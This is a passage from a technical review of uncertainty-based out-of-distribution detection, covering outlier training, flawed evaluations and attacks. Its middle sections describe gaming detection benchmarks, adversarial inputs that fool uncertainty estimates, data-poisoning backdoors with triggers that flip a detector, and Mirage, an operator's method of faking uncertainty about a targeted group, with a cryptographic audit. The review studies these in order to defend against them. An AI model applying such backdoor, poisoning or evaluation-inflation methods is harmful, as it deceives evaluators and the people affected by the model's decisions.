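The last row of the table shows the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, which Shah trained on a mixture of unlabelled leaves and outliers. It did worse than the methods with clean outliers, and on cars and flowers it barely differed from the network with separate outputs, which used no outliers. Most photographs taken in an orchard would probably show leaves, so a real stream might contain an even smaller share of outliers than Shah's mixture.

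Shah also found that the two halves of the loss conflicted. With a high learning rate and a large outlier weight, Outlier Exposure made the network assign nearly equal probabilities to every class even for the leaves it was meant to classify. Training from scratch with the penalty was unstable on a dataset of this size, so Shah had to slowly fine-tune a trained classifier. In early attempts with the unlabelled mixture, validation accuracy dropped by 20%.

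Transfer was probably easier because the leaf data are so narrow. Cars, textures, flowers and the ImageNet-O objects all differ from apple leaves in obvious ways, and the network had already learned thousands of kinds of detail from ImageNet. The study doesn't test leaves from other crops or apple diseases outside the five classes, which would be harder to detect. It also doesn't measure accuracy on valid leaves in unusual conditions, such as frost or poor light, where Outlier Exposure most harmed the CIFAR-10 classifier.

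## How can the results be gamed and the models attacked?

Researchers can make a detector look better than it is by training and testing it on similar outliers, by tuning it on the test data, or by scoring familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Attackers can raise or lower a network's evidence with small changes to an input, and training on outliers hasn't prevented this. They can also tamper with the training data so that a hidden pattern makes the detector fail. An organisation can train its own model to be unsure about people it wants to turn away.

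### Flattering evaluations

A good detection score is weak evidence that a model will detect new kinds of input if its developers trained or tuned it on data similar to the test outliers. The overlap is sometimes obvious, as when the 2018 Prior Network was trained on some CIFAR-100 photographs and tested on others. It is harder to spot when developers tune a model on the test outliers themselves.

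Tuning can inflate a result even when nobody cheats. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and their AUROCs on the test outliers vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 3.7 points better than it is. Reverse KL's advantage over forward KL on LSUN and TinyImageNet was about that size. Choosing the uncertainty score after seeing the results can matter far more, since on the noisy digits one score was worse than guessing and another was nearly perfect.

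A network can also learn to detect a dataset's signature, such as the way its images were compressed, instead of unfamiliar content. A perfect score is a reason to suspect this. Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-100 network detected LSUN's scenes perfectly in all five runs but barely detected CIFAR-10. This may be because LSUN and TinyImageNet, the source of the network's training outliers, share traces of how their images were shrunk, which the CIFAR photographs lack. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation.

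### Keeping training and test outliers apart

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses a stricter protocol. Its data are time series, such as heartbeats or wrist movements, from 158 datasets in two public archives, UCR (one channel per recording) and UEA (several channels). Each dataset is used in turn as the in-distribution data. Other datasets with the same type of signal are near-OOD, and those with other types are far-OOD.

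The near-OOD tests use networks trained with far outliers, and the far-OOD tests use networks trained with near ones. For example, a heartbeat classifier might train with audio recordings as outliers and then have to reject unfamiliar heartbeat data. Good results therefore can't come from having seen the same type of shift in training.

Their own method, HyperTF, maps each recording to a point on a sphere and measures its distance from the training classes. It uses outliers to shape this map, not to penalise confidence. The table gives the false-positive rate, in per cent, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID recordings:

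| Training and score | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure, top probability | 72.6 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 69.3 |
| HyperTF without outliers, distance | 12.9 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| HyperTF with outliers, distance | 12.6 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| HyperTF with blended outliers, distance | 12.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

The outliers helped HyperTF by about a point at most, and on UEA's far tests they made it worse until Lunardi and colleagues blended them to add variety. On the near tests, Outlier Exposure did worse than using no outliers. A plain network scored by its top probability had false-positive rates of 67.0% on UCR and 62.5% on UEA, compared with 72.6% and 76.1% after Outlier Exposure. But top probability is a poor score for these data anyway, since the plain network's AUROC on the near tests was only about 55%. The comparison shows that Outlier Exposure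 can fail to help under this protocol, but one architecture on one type of data can't show how often.

In the far tests, the protocol also combines the mismatch between training and test data with a smaller and less varied training set, because there are many fewer near outliers than far ones. Lunardi and colleagues consider this realistic, because developers often have few outliers and those are only loosely representative.

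They also object to the common practice of hiding some classes of a dataset during training and using them as the test outliers. All the recordings then come from the same sensors, while real shifts often involve new equipment. Using separate datasets avoids that problem, but a detector could again succeed by recognising a dataset's signature, such as its sensor or sampling rate.

Keeping the outliers separate also doesn't prevent researchers from tuning on the test sets. Lunardi and colleagues report how each component of HyperTF affects detection on the full UEA archive. If they used those results to choose the components, the UEA figures make detection look somewhat better than it is, and the UCR figures are the better check.

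### Counting an extra class

Vacuity has the number of classes in its numerator, so a researcher can raise it just by counting an extra class. McNamara found that published code does this only for OOD inputs, apparently by accident.

Suppose a language model answers questions with four options. Its precision is 10 on a familiar question and 11 on an unfamiliar one, so it wrongly has more evidence on the unfamiliar one. The vacuities are 0.40 and 0.36, and the detector fails. If the evaluation code counts five options for the unfamiliar question, that question's vacuity rises to 0.45 and the detector seems to work, although the model's output hasn't changed.

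Counting the extra option for both questions does no harm. If $m$ classes with no evidence join every input's list, a vacuity of $u$ becomes

$$u' = \frac{u\,(K+m)}{K+m\,u}$$

which rises with $u$. The ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. In McNamara's test on one pair of datasets, the AUROC was 58.1% with four classes for both, and still 58.1% with eight for both. With four for the ID questions and eight for the OOD ones, it was 92.6%.

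The mistake matters in practice because it spread through shared code. ARC, a set of school science questions, has exactly four options in 99.5% of its 7,787 questions, but the configuration file of an earlier project listed five. At least two later projects have the same setting, including one for a variant called information-bottleneck EDL, which limits the evidence a model can produce. McNamara reran that project's code on a language model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, another set of four-option science questions. The AUROC figures, in per cent, use vacuity as the score:

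| Test questions | Standard EDL, five options | Standard EDL, four options | Bottleneck EDL, five options | Bottleneck EDL, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 85.5 | 54.6 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| ARC, hard | 86.6 | 60.1 | 96.7 | 67.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 87.3 | 65.0 | 94.1 | 59.7 |
| MMLU mathematics | 95.1 | 91.8 | 97.9 | 86.5 |

With the counts matched, vacuity barely separates the easy ARC questions from the training data. It still works well on mathematics, which is much less like the training data. The mismatch had hidden this difference by making every test set look easy to distinguish from the training data.

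McNamara's figures don't fully support her suggestion that comparisons between methods within the affected papers remain sound because the same setting applied to every method. On CommonsenseQA, the bottleneck method leads by seven points with five options but trails by five points with four. Questions in that dataset have five options, so matching the counts meant dropping those whose answer was the fifth, but the reduced set was the same for both methods.

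Checking whether vacuity exceeds one would catch some of these errors. It can't exceed one when the code uses the same number of classes throughout, but a flat output over four classes has a vacuity of 1.25 if the numerator uses five.

### Altered inputs

Attackers alter inputs to fool a deployed model rather than readers of its results. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes over-confidence attacks, which make a network too sure, from under-confidence attacks, which make it too unsure. An attacker would use an over-confidence attack to get a forged document accepted without review, or an under-confidence attack to overwhelm the reviewers with cases.

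Small changes to an image can be enough because it has so many pixels. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes outputs Dir(1, 1, 1) for a lorry. To raise the precision $S$ from 3 to 103, the level of a typical cat, an attacker must raise $\ln S$ by about 3.5. Suppose also that moving any one of a CIFAR photograph's 3,072 pixel values across its whole brightness range would change $\ln S$ by only 0.1, and that the effects add up. The attacker then needs to move each value in the right direction by only 1.2% of the range, or three of 256 brightness levels.

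The outlier penalty doesn't directly prevent this. It lowers the evidence at each training outlier but includes no term for how quickly the evidence rises nearby.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues attacked four kinds of network that output Dirichlet distributions. Only one, the Prior Network, was trained on outliers. The others were the original evidential network; a Posterior Network, which bases its evidence on the estimated density of the training data; and a network that learns from the predictions of an ensemble.

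In one experiment, researchers altered CIFAR-10 photographs to change the predicted class, then measured how well differential entropy distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. With changes of up to 0.5 on their measure of size, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 92.9% to 37.6% for the Prior Network and from 98.7% to 7.8% for the Posterior Network.

These drops overstate the damage to the uncertainty estimates. For an uninformative score, the area under the precision-recall curve equals the share of positives, and the positives here are probably the correct predictions, since the starting values are so high. A successful attack leaves few correct predictions, which lowers the area even if the score ranks predictions as well as before. The Posterior Network's 7.8% may mostly reflect how few of its predictions were still correct. Kopetzki and colleagues found that the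 Prior Network's predictions held up slightly better under attack, and suggest that training on outliers may be the reason.

A more direct test is whether the uncertainty can be used to detect altered photographs. With equal numbers of altered and original photographs, guessing gives an area of 50%, and the worst possible ranking gives about 31%. For alterations of size 0.5, the Prior Network scored 55.6% and the Posterior Network 42.1%. At size 4, they scored 35.4% and 31.2%, so both networks were usually more certain about the altered photographs than about the originals. A likely reason is that an attack on the class raises one logit, which also adds evidence.

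Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty itself. They altered photographs of house numbers to lower their differential entropy, so that they would pass as CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, in per cent, for telling the two datasets apart:

| Network | No attack | Size 0.1 | Size 0.5 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 54.4 | 40.7 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
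| Posterior Network | 81.8 | 60.5 | 23.3 | 18.1 |
| Learned from an ensemble | 82.8 | 72.0 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| Original evidential network | 80.3 | 58.2 | 34.6 | 21.0 |

The paper describes the house numbers as the positives, but its figures are possible only if the CIFAR-10 photographs are the positives. The standard test sets contain 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 26,032 house numbers. With the house numbers as positives, no ranking could score below 50%, yet two of the networks score 15.4%. That is exactly the worst possible score with the photographs as positives, when guessing would score about 28%. If the photographs are the positives, changes of size 0.5 already left three of the four networks doing worse than guessing.

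The attack also works in the other direction. Altering the CIFAR-10 photographs to look unfamiliar, while leaving the house numbers unchanged, lowered the Prior Network's area under the curve to 17.9%.

The Prior Network was the weakest of the four even before the attack, despite being trained on outliers, so this experiment is a poor test of how well a good Prior Network would resist. The paper's appendix gives the loss as forward KL and a typical target concentration of only 10 for the correct class. With ten classes, the target precision is then 19 for a familiar photograph and 10 for an outlier, so the two targets are close together.

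The published version of the study, by Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), reached the same conclusions about all three tasks.

### Whether Prior Networks make attacks costlier

Uncertainty can help catch an attack only if the altered input looks unfamiliar to the network. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows about the detector can try to cause an error and avoid detection at the same time. A defence therefore needs to be tested against such adaptive attacks.

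Malinin and Gales claimed in 2019 that adaptive attacks on Prior Networks take much more computation. They used altered training images as the outliers instead of photographs of other objects. The network had to classify an altered image of a cat correctly but with little evidence, so in the three-class example its target was Dir(2, 1, 1) instead of the usual Dir(101, 1, 1). The mutual information is 0.21 nats for the first target and 0.008 nats for the second, so a successful attack must change the predicted class without raising the mutual information much.

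The attackers in the experiment knew the network's weights and could change each pixel by up to 30 brightness levels. Malinin and Gales measured a joint success rate, which combines how often attacks change the predicted class with how often they escape detection and can't exceed 0.5. After 1,000 steps of optimisation on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.25 for the Prior Network and 0.5 for the alternatives, including a network with standard adversarial training, which uses altered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-100 the Prior Network's advantage was smaller. The researchers also built attacks on a separately trained copy of the network, without using the target network's weights, and these failed completely.

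The attacks may not have been the strongest available. Their objective was to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes, which constrains the differences between logits but not the total evidence. The detector used mutual information, which depends on both. Malinin and Gales also tried an objective that covered the whole Dirichlet, but they found it harder to optimise and the resulting attacks weaker. An attacker might do better by optimising for the class and the total evidence in some other way. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that they tested only attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel.

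The result also doesn't carry over to networks trained with ordinary outliers. Kopetzki and colleagues' Prior Network, which had no altered images among its outliers, detected attacks little better than guessing.

### Comparing several views of an input

*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) proposes a defence for networks that are already trained. It makes several slightly transformed copies of the input, chosen so that the right answer stays the same, and runs the network on each. If the outputs conflict, it reduces the evidence. The idea is that an attack tuned to one exact image may not work on the transformed copies.

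One of its two measures of conflict is how much each class's concentration varies between views:

$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{standard deviation of }\alpha_k}{\text{mean of }\alpha_k}$$

If one view gives Dir(101, 1, 1) and another gives Dir(1, 101, 1), the ratio is 0.98 for "cat" and "dog" and zero for "fox", so the measure is 0.65. It is zero when the two outputs are identical. The other measure rises when a single view has strong evidence for more than one class.

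That second measure makes ignorance and noise harder to tell apart. A familiar but ambiguous photograph should get Dir(34, 34, 34) in every view. The views agree, but each has strong evidence for three classes, so the method would remove evidence that the network should keep. This problem follows from how the method defines conflict, and it would hardly show up on datasets with few ambiguous images.

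Barker and colleagues measure coverage, the share of inputs on which the network gives an answer instead of abstaining. In the best cases across a range of datasets and attacks, their method reduced coverage by about 55% on OOD data and 90% on attacked data, with little loss on ID data. An attacker who knew the method's transformations could look for a change to the input that works under all of them. This would be harder than fooling the network once, but it might still be possible.

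### Tampered training data

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by tampering with its training data. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger.

In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) designed a backdoor that targets the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas most backdoors make a network confuse one known class with another. Their attacker can see and alter a tenth of the labelled training set but has no access to the model. The altered examples train the network to associate some faint patterns with high confidence and others with low confidence. At test time, the attacker adds the first kind of pattern to unfamiliar images and the second kind to familiar ones.

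On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with uncommon objects as the outliers, the AUROC was 84.1% on clean images and 2.3% with the triggers. On photographs of public figures, it fell from 97.9% to 2.7%. Nine earlier backdoor methods had reduced the Cityscapes AUROC only to between 44% and 60%. Against the newer attack, none of seven published defences raised it above 15.8%.

A developer who tests only on clean images would not notice the backdoor, because the network did as well on them as networks with other backdoors. But the 2.3% applies to an attacker who alters both groups of test images. Someone who controls only their own input, such as a person trying to get one unfamiliar object past a detector, can alter only one of those groups. Taghavi and Mirzaei also had to imitate real outliers by distorting familiar images, so their triggers weren't fitted to any particular unfamiliar object.

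The networks in this study were trained normally, without outliers, so what follows about outlier sets is inference. Developers collect outliers in bulk, often from the web, and check them less carefully than labelled data. Outlier images need no labels, and the loss removes the network's evidence for whatever they show. Someone who can add images to the set can therefore lower the network's evidence for familiar inputs of their choice.

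We can estimate how few images this might take from the optimum of the reverse KL loss. Suppose hairless cats make up 0.1% of the labelled photographs, the outlier weight is $\gamma = 10$, and the network can't tell labelled hairless cats from any among the outliers. If 45 of 50,000 outliers (0.09%) also show hairless cats, the optimal evidence for them falls to a tenth of its target. A real network might respond less, or might learn to tell the added photographs from the labelled ones and ignore them. No experiment has settled which happens, but the calculation suggests that rare groups are the most vulnerable, since the number of photographs needed grows with the group's share of the labelled data.

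Raising the evidence for an unfamiliar input through the outlier set looks harder, because the penalty on outliers only lowers evidence. Methods that use unlabelled data for more than a penalty are more plausible targets. For example, an attacker might get mislabelled images into the labelled set through Peng and colleagues' filter. Training on inputs received in deployment, as Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose, would give anyone who can send inputs some influence over the training data.

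There is related evidence that attacks can cause needless uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues on systems that pass an input to a person or a backup when they can't certify the model's answer. Poisoned training data made many inputs trigger this fallback, which makes the system slower or more expensive to run.

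### A dishonest operator

The remaining threat comes from the model's owner. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender trains its model to be uncertain about them, then puts them through a long review or demands more documents. Many applicants give up, and the lender's records show cautious handling of uncertain cases instead of rejections.

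Their training method, called Mirage, uses ordinary cross-entropy for most people and a penalty on confidence for the targeted group. The penalty is the KL divergence from the network's class probabilities to the target

$$t_k = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{for the correct class}\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{for every other class}\end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the target is the even split that Outlier Exposure uses for outliers. A small positive $\varepsilon$ gives the correct class a slightly higher probability than the others. For a loan model with two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target gives the correct class a probability of 60%. The lender still learns who would repay, but a confidence threshold above 60% excludes the whole group as "uncertain".

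Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an owner can add neurons to a network that change its logits by a chosen amount within a chosen region of inputs and nowhere else. Showing that a lender ran its network correctly therefore doesn't rule out false uncertainty, because the neurons that produce it are part of the network.

In the experiments, the method barely affected accuracy:

| Task | Targeted group | Share of data (%) | Accuracy in the group, before and after (%) | Calibration gap (percentage points) |
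|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0 | 92.0, 92.2 | 58 |
| Age from a face | White men | 22.9 | 61.7, 61.8 | 33 |
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2 | 93.6, 93.7 | 11 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4 | 76.3, 76.3 | 9 |

The audit exposes the lender by checking whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 60% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 60% confidence are correct. Under Mirage, the model is right about the targeted loan applicants 94% of the time but reports 60% confidence. The audit sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The last column of the table shows the difference in the bin where Mirage puts its targets.

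An auditor can't trust confidence figures that a lender could have made up, but the lender won't want to hand over its model. Confidential Guardian uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

1. The lender commits to one fixed model, in a form that hides the weights but prevents it from switching models later.
2. The lender runs that model on the auditor's reference data and proves that each output is genuine.
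3. It then proves which bin each prediction belongs in, and whether every bin's calibration gap is below a public limit.
4. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The proof took 0.4 seconds per person for the loan model on a laptop. For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds per photograph, so a reference set of 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

Choosing a limit for the gap is difficult. A limit of ten points would catch the loan model but miss the income model, whose gap is nine. A stricter limit would produce false alarms in small bins, because the accuracy of 100 predictions at 60% confidence typically varies by about five points by chance. Genuinely uncertain cases in the same bin also make the targeted ones harder to detect by shrinking the gap. If the loan bin held only targeted applicants, its gap would be about 34 points. The measured gap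 was 11, so roughly two-thirds of the bin were probably other people.

The attack in the experiments was also easier to detect than it had to be. When it targeted willow trees, the calibration error averaged over all predictions rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Changing the confidence of the targeted 1% of images can raise that average by at most 0.02, so most of the increase came from other images. A careful owner could recalibrate the model on those other images to make the attack harder to detect, although the 58-point gap in the willow trees' own bin would probably remain.

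The audit works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted group, and Rabanser and colleagues found that detection weakened as they removed more of that group from the data. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular group may not know whom to include. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be poorly calibrated by accident.

Networks that output evidence have a further gap, which follows from the formulas but which Rabanser and colleagues didn't test. Calibration checks use class probabilities, but an operator might refuse decisions based on total evidence. A Prior Network can output Dir(2.94, 0.03, 0.03) instead of Dir(101, 1, 1). Both give the first class a probability of 98%, so the change doesn't show up in a calibration check, but the precision falls from 103 to 3, the same as for an outlier. Networks whose evidence can't be negative are less exposed,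 since only a flat Dirichlet brings their precision that low. For a Prior Network, an auditor would have to compare how often the model withholds decisions from different groups, and how often those decisions would have been right.

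## Can the risks be reduced, or the outlier data dispensed with?

Developers can often do without outlier data. Several methods trained only on familiar inputs match or beat Prior Networks on standard tests. Distilling many networks into one also makes uncertainty fall as the training set grows. These methods can still fail when an unfamiliar input produces internal features similar to those of familiar inputs. Some methods have mathematical guarantees, but only for inputs very far from the training data or for small changes to a given input.

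### Evidence from a density

A Prior Network can output any amount of evidence on inputs unlike both its training data and its outliers. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, prevent this by tying evidence to an estimate of where the training data lie. An encoder compresses each input $x$ into a short list of features $z$. A normalizing flow, which models a probability density by bending a simple distribution through invertible steps, then estimates how densely each class fills the space of features. The evidence for class $k$ is

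$$e_k(x) = N_k\,p(z\mid k)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples in the class and $p(z\mid k)$ is the estimated density.

A density must integrate to one, so raising it on the training data lowers it elsewhere, without any need to train on outliers. Suppose the training set has 1,000 cats, described by a single feature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. A photograph at the centre gets 399 units of evidence for "cat". A photograph three standard deviations away gets 4.4, and at five standard deviations the figure is 0.0015. With 2,000 cats, each figure would double.

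That restores the link between evidence and sample size that other evidential losses lack, but only loosely, because a density also depends on the scale of the features. If the encoder shrinks a six-dimensional feature space by half in every direction, the density rises 64-fold, and so does the evidence, without any new training data. The loss rewards such shrinking. It has the same optimum as Belief Matching, and the penalty weight of $10^{-5}$ in the original experiments corresponds to a target of 100,000 units of evidence per familiar input, regardless of dataset size. Batch normalisation after the encoder fixes the overall scale but doesn't stop each class from shrinking into a tight cluster.

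The density still greatly improves detection. Charpentier and colleagues tested it on measurements from electric motors, with two of the 11 classes withheld as OOD data. The area under the precision–recall curve was 88.7% for the full method, 82.6% with an ordinary cross-entropy loss and 31.2% without the density.

They also compared small CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers, using total evidence as the score. The area was 72.8% for the Posterior Network and 56.6% for a reverse KL Prior Network. When the house numbers' pixel values ranged up to 255 instead of 1, the area rose to 100.0% for the Posterior Network and fell to 17.8% for the Prior Network. If the test used a fifth of CIFAR-10's 60,000 photographs and the standard 26,032 house numbers, 17.8% is the lowest possible area. In that case, the Prior Network had more evidence for practically every out-of-range image than for any CIFAR-10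 photograph.

However, the comparison puts Prior Networks at a disadvantage. Their only training outliers were uniform noise, and the reverse KL network classified 62.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 92.5% in Malinin and Gales's experiments.

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replace the separate class densities with one density for all the data. The network predicts class probabilities $\hat p_k(x)$ separately, and the concentrations are

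$$\alpha_k(x) = \alpha_k^{\text{prior}} + N_H\,p(z)\,\hat p_k(x)$$

This needs less computation, but $N_H$ is a constant scaled with the number of features, so the formula no longer includes the number of training examples.

### When unfamiliar images have familiar features

Low evidence in the empty parts of feature space helps only if the encoder maps unfamiliar images there. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with two features so they could plot the whole space. Uncertainty was high away from the training data, as intended, but the encoder placed OOD images in the same region as the ID ones, a failure called feature collapse.

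The classification loss makes collapse likely because it rewards features that separate cats from dogs, but not features that separate cats from everything else. If the features measure only ear shape and fur colour, a toy cat may get the same values as a live one, and so the same density. Using more features might preserve the difference, but Charpentier and colleagues found that too many lowered performance. Densities are harder to estimate in higher dimensions.

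In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the density gave no advantage over Belief Matching, which doesn't use a density. For CIFAR-10 networks scored by mutual information, the Posterior Network's AUROC was 94.4% on house numbers, 89.8% on pictures of clothes and 86.3% on TinyImageNet, between one and four points below Belief Matching on each. The Natural Posterior Network did much worse, at 17.8% to 26.3% on the same test sets. Its AUROC was 54.6% to 67.0% when scored by differential entropy, so the choice of score explains only part of the failure.

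### Changing the loss instead

Another approach keeps the usual evidential output and changes how the network learns from labelled examples. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, address the problem that a training example with zero evidence produces no gradient. For an example whose correct class is $y$, they add the term

$$-u\,\ln e_y$$

where $u$ is the vacuity, which they treat as a constant when computing gradients. If $e_y = e^{z_y}$, the gradient at the correct logit is $-u$. An example with no evidence therefore gets the strongest push, and one with plenty gets almost none.

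In 2025, Pandey and colleagues extended the method to other ways of turning logits into evidence, and switched the term off once the logit for the correct class was positive. Accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 76.0% on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, but from 49.1% to 77.0% with five labelled photographs per class.

They also tested whether the five-photograph networks could distinguish CIFAR-100 from house numbers. With a moderate penalty on wrong evidence, the new term raised the AUROC from 63.3% to 88.2% without any outliers. But the score was one minus the top class probability, so the result doesn't show that vacuity improved. The higher accuracy may explain much of the gain. A network that gives many of its own training classes almost no evidence also gives them nearly equal class probabilities, so familiar photographs score like unfamiliar ones. The new term corrects this on familiar photographs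 but doesn't constrain the network's outputs on house numbers.

Calibration error is a misleading measure of the same repair. With a strong penalty on wrong evidence, the unrepaired CIFAR-100 network had a calibration error of 1.6%, but its accuracy had fallen to 34.3%. It gave the classes near-equal probabilities on many photographs, so its low confidence matched its low accuracy. The repaired network was about 70% accurate, but its calibration error was 26.4% because it was far too unsure.

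Constraining evidence directly may do more for detection, as the loss by Tang and colleagues did on the blood-cell task.

#### Predicting numbers

Regression networks predict a number, such as an apple's weight, and an evidential version also outputs evidence for it. The usual distribution is the normal-inverse-gamma, which describes uncertainty about both the mean and the variance of a bell curve. The Natural Posterior Network again takes its evidence $n$ from a density and averages its prediction $\mu$ with a default value:

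$$\mu_{\text{post}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\mu_{\text{prior}} + n\,\mu}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}$$

Suppose the default weight is 150 grams with one unit of evidence, and the network predicts 200 grams. If the prediction has 99 units of evidence, the answer is 199.5 grams, and if it has 0.01 units, the answer is 150.5 grams.

Without a density, ordinary regression data may not determine the evidence at all. If $\lambda$ is the evidence for the mean and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the noise, averaging over the unknown mean and variance gives a bell-shaped prediction whose squared width is

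$$\frac{\beta\,(1+\lambda)}{\alpha\,\lambda}$$

With $\alpha$ fixed, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ give the same width as $\lambda = 99$ and $\beta = 1.98$. Both fit every observation equally well, so the likelihood can't be used to distinguish one unit of evidence from 99. The best-known method of this kind, deep evidential regression, adds a penalty on evidence. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis showing that a degenerate distribution still minimizes its full loss, which suggests that the method's good results come from how training happens to proceed.

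#### Language models

Information-bottleneck EDL penalises a language model for how much information its internal representations retain, which limits the evidence it produces when answering multiple-choice questions. According to McNamara, in the original experiments on Llama3-8B, an open-weight language model, the method mostly kept or improved accuracy and reduced calibration error.

It is less impressive at detecting unfamiliar questions. McNamara also tested it in an independent implementation with matched option counts. With vacuity as the score, the bottleneck version had a slightly higher AUROC than standard EDL on the closer test, the easy ARC science questions (54.5% against 49.4%), but a much lower one on the more distant test, mathematics (72.3% against 89.8%).

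The meaning of evidence is also unclear here, because the classes are the letters A to D, and B may stand for "friction" in one question and "a frog" in the next. Evidence for B can't be a count of similar B examples the way evidence for "cat" could be.

### Outliers made from the network's own features

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, create artificial outliers without collecting or generating any images. Their network is an ordinary classifier, not an evidential one. They first train it past the point where it classifies every training image correctly. By then, the features of each class have usually gathered around their average, and the class averages lie at equal distances from a common centre, an arrangement called neural collapse. They then mix the features of two images from different classes:

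$$h_{\text{mix}} = t\,h_i + (1-t)\,h_j, \qquad 0 < t < 1$$

With $K$ classes in this arrangement, a point halfway between two class averages lies at a fraction

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right)}$$

of their distance from the centre. The fraction is 0.5 for three classes and 0.67 for ten. The mixtures stand in for unfamiliar images that resemble several classes at once, and an auxiliary part of the network trains their features to stay closer to the centre than those of real images. After training, the developers discard this part and compute a detection score from the classifier.

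The published algorithm doesn't follow this reasoning closely. It rescales every mixture to length one, which removes the natural difference in length, and then draws each mixture's target distance at random. The auxiliary part can't learn to predict a random target. Removing the distance losses lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about 4%, so they have some effect, but the geometric argument may not explain it.

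BootOOD had an AUROC of 92.4% on OOD images similar to CIFAR-10, compared with 94.1% for Outlier Exposure. It was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 itself, at 95.1% against 94.2%. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beat every method trained on real outliers, with an AUROC of 83.1%. That result depends on how well the other methods were trained. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, Outlier Exposure reached 88.3% on similar images for CIFAR-100, though the test sets may have differed.

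The choice of score weakens the result further. Feature length, which the training is meant to make informative, gave the 92.4% on CIFAR-10 but only 43.1% on CIFAR-100, worse than guessing. The 83.1% came from entropy. Wang and colleagues say they chose the score for each dataset using only in-distribution validation images, but such images can't show which score detects unfamiliar ones best. With top class probability as the score on CIFAR-10, BootOOD reached 89.2%, compared with 87.7% for a plain network.

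### Distilling many networks into one

An ensemble gives evidence a clearer meaning because several trained networks can disagree. Where the data settle the answer, their predictions should be close together, and where the data leave it open, they can differ. Running many networks on every input is expensive, so distillation trains a single network to output a Dirichlet that fits their predictions. With $M$ networks and $N$ training inputs, the loss is

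$$-\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln \mathrm{Dir}\!\left(\mathbf p^{(j)}(x_i)\mid\boldsymbol\alpha(x_i)\right)$$

where $\mathbf p^{(j)}(x_i)$ is the list of class probabilities from network $j$. Here the target is the spread of the predictions, not a precision that the developers chose, so more data can narrow it.

Shen and colleagues compared two ways of producing the spread. The ensemble trains every network on the same data from a different random start, while their own bootstrap method trains each network on a different random 80% of the data. In their experiment, the distilled network's mutual information fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, unlike that of the other evidential methods.

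The spread has the right trend, but its size may be wrong. The averages of random 80% subsets have only half the standard deviation of averages from fresh datasets of the original size, because the subsets share most of their examples. A Dirichlet fitted to label frequencies from such subsets of 1,000 blurred photographs would therefore have about 4,000 units of evidence, ignoring differences caused by the random starts.

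The table gives AUROC in per cent, with mutual information as the score. Belief Matching, which needs only one network and no outliers, is the baseline.

| Trained on | Test images | Belief Matching | Distilled ensemble | Distilled bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.5 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of clothes | 93.6 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 87.4 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
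| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.5 | 78.1 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Pictures of clothes | 74.6 | 79.6 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 71.4 | 76.6 | – |

Distillation barely improves detection on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the ensemble version gains five to seven points and Shen and colleagues report a clear advantage for the bootstrap version.

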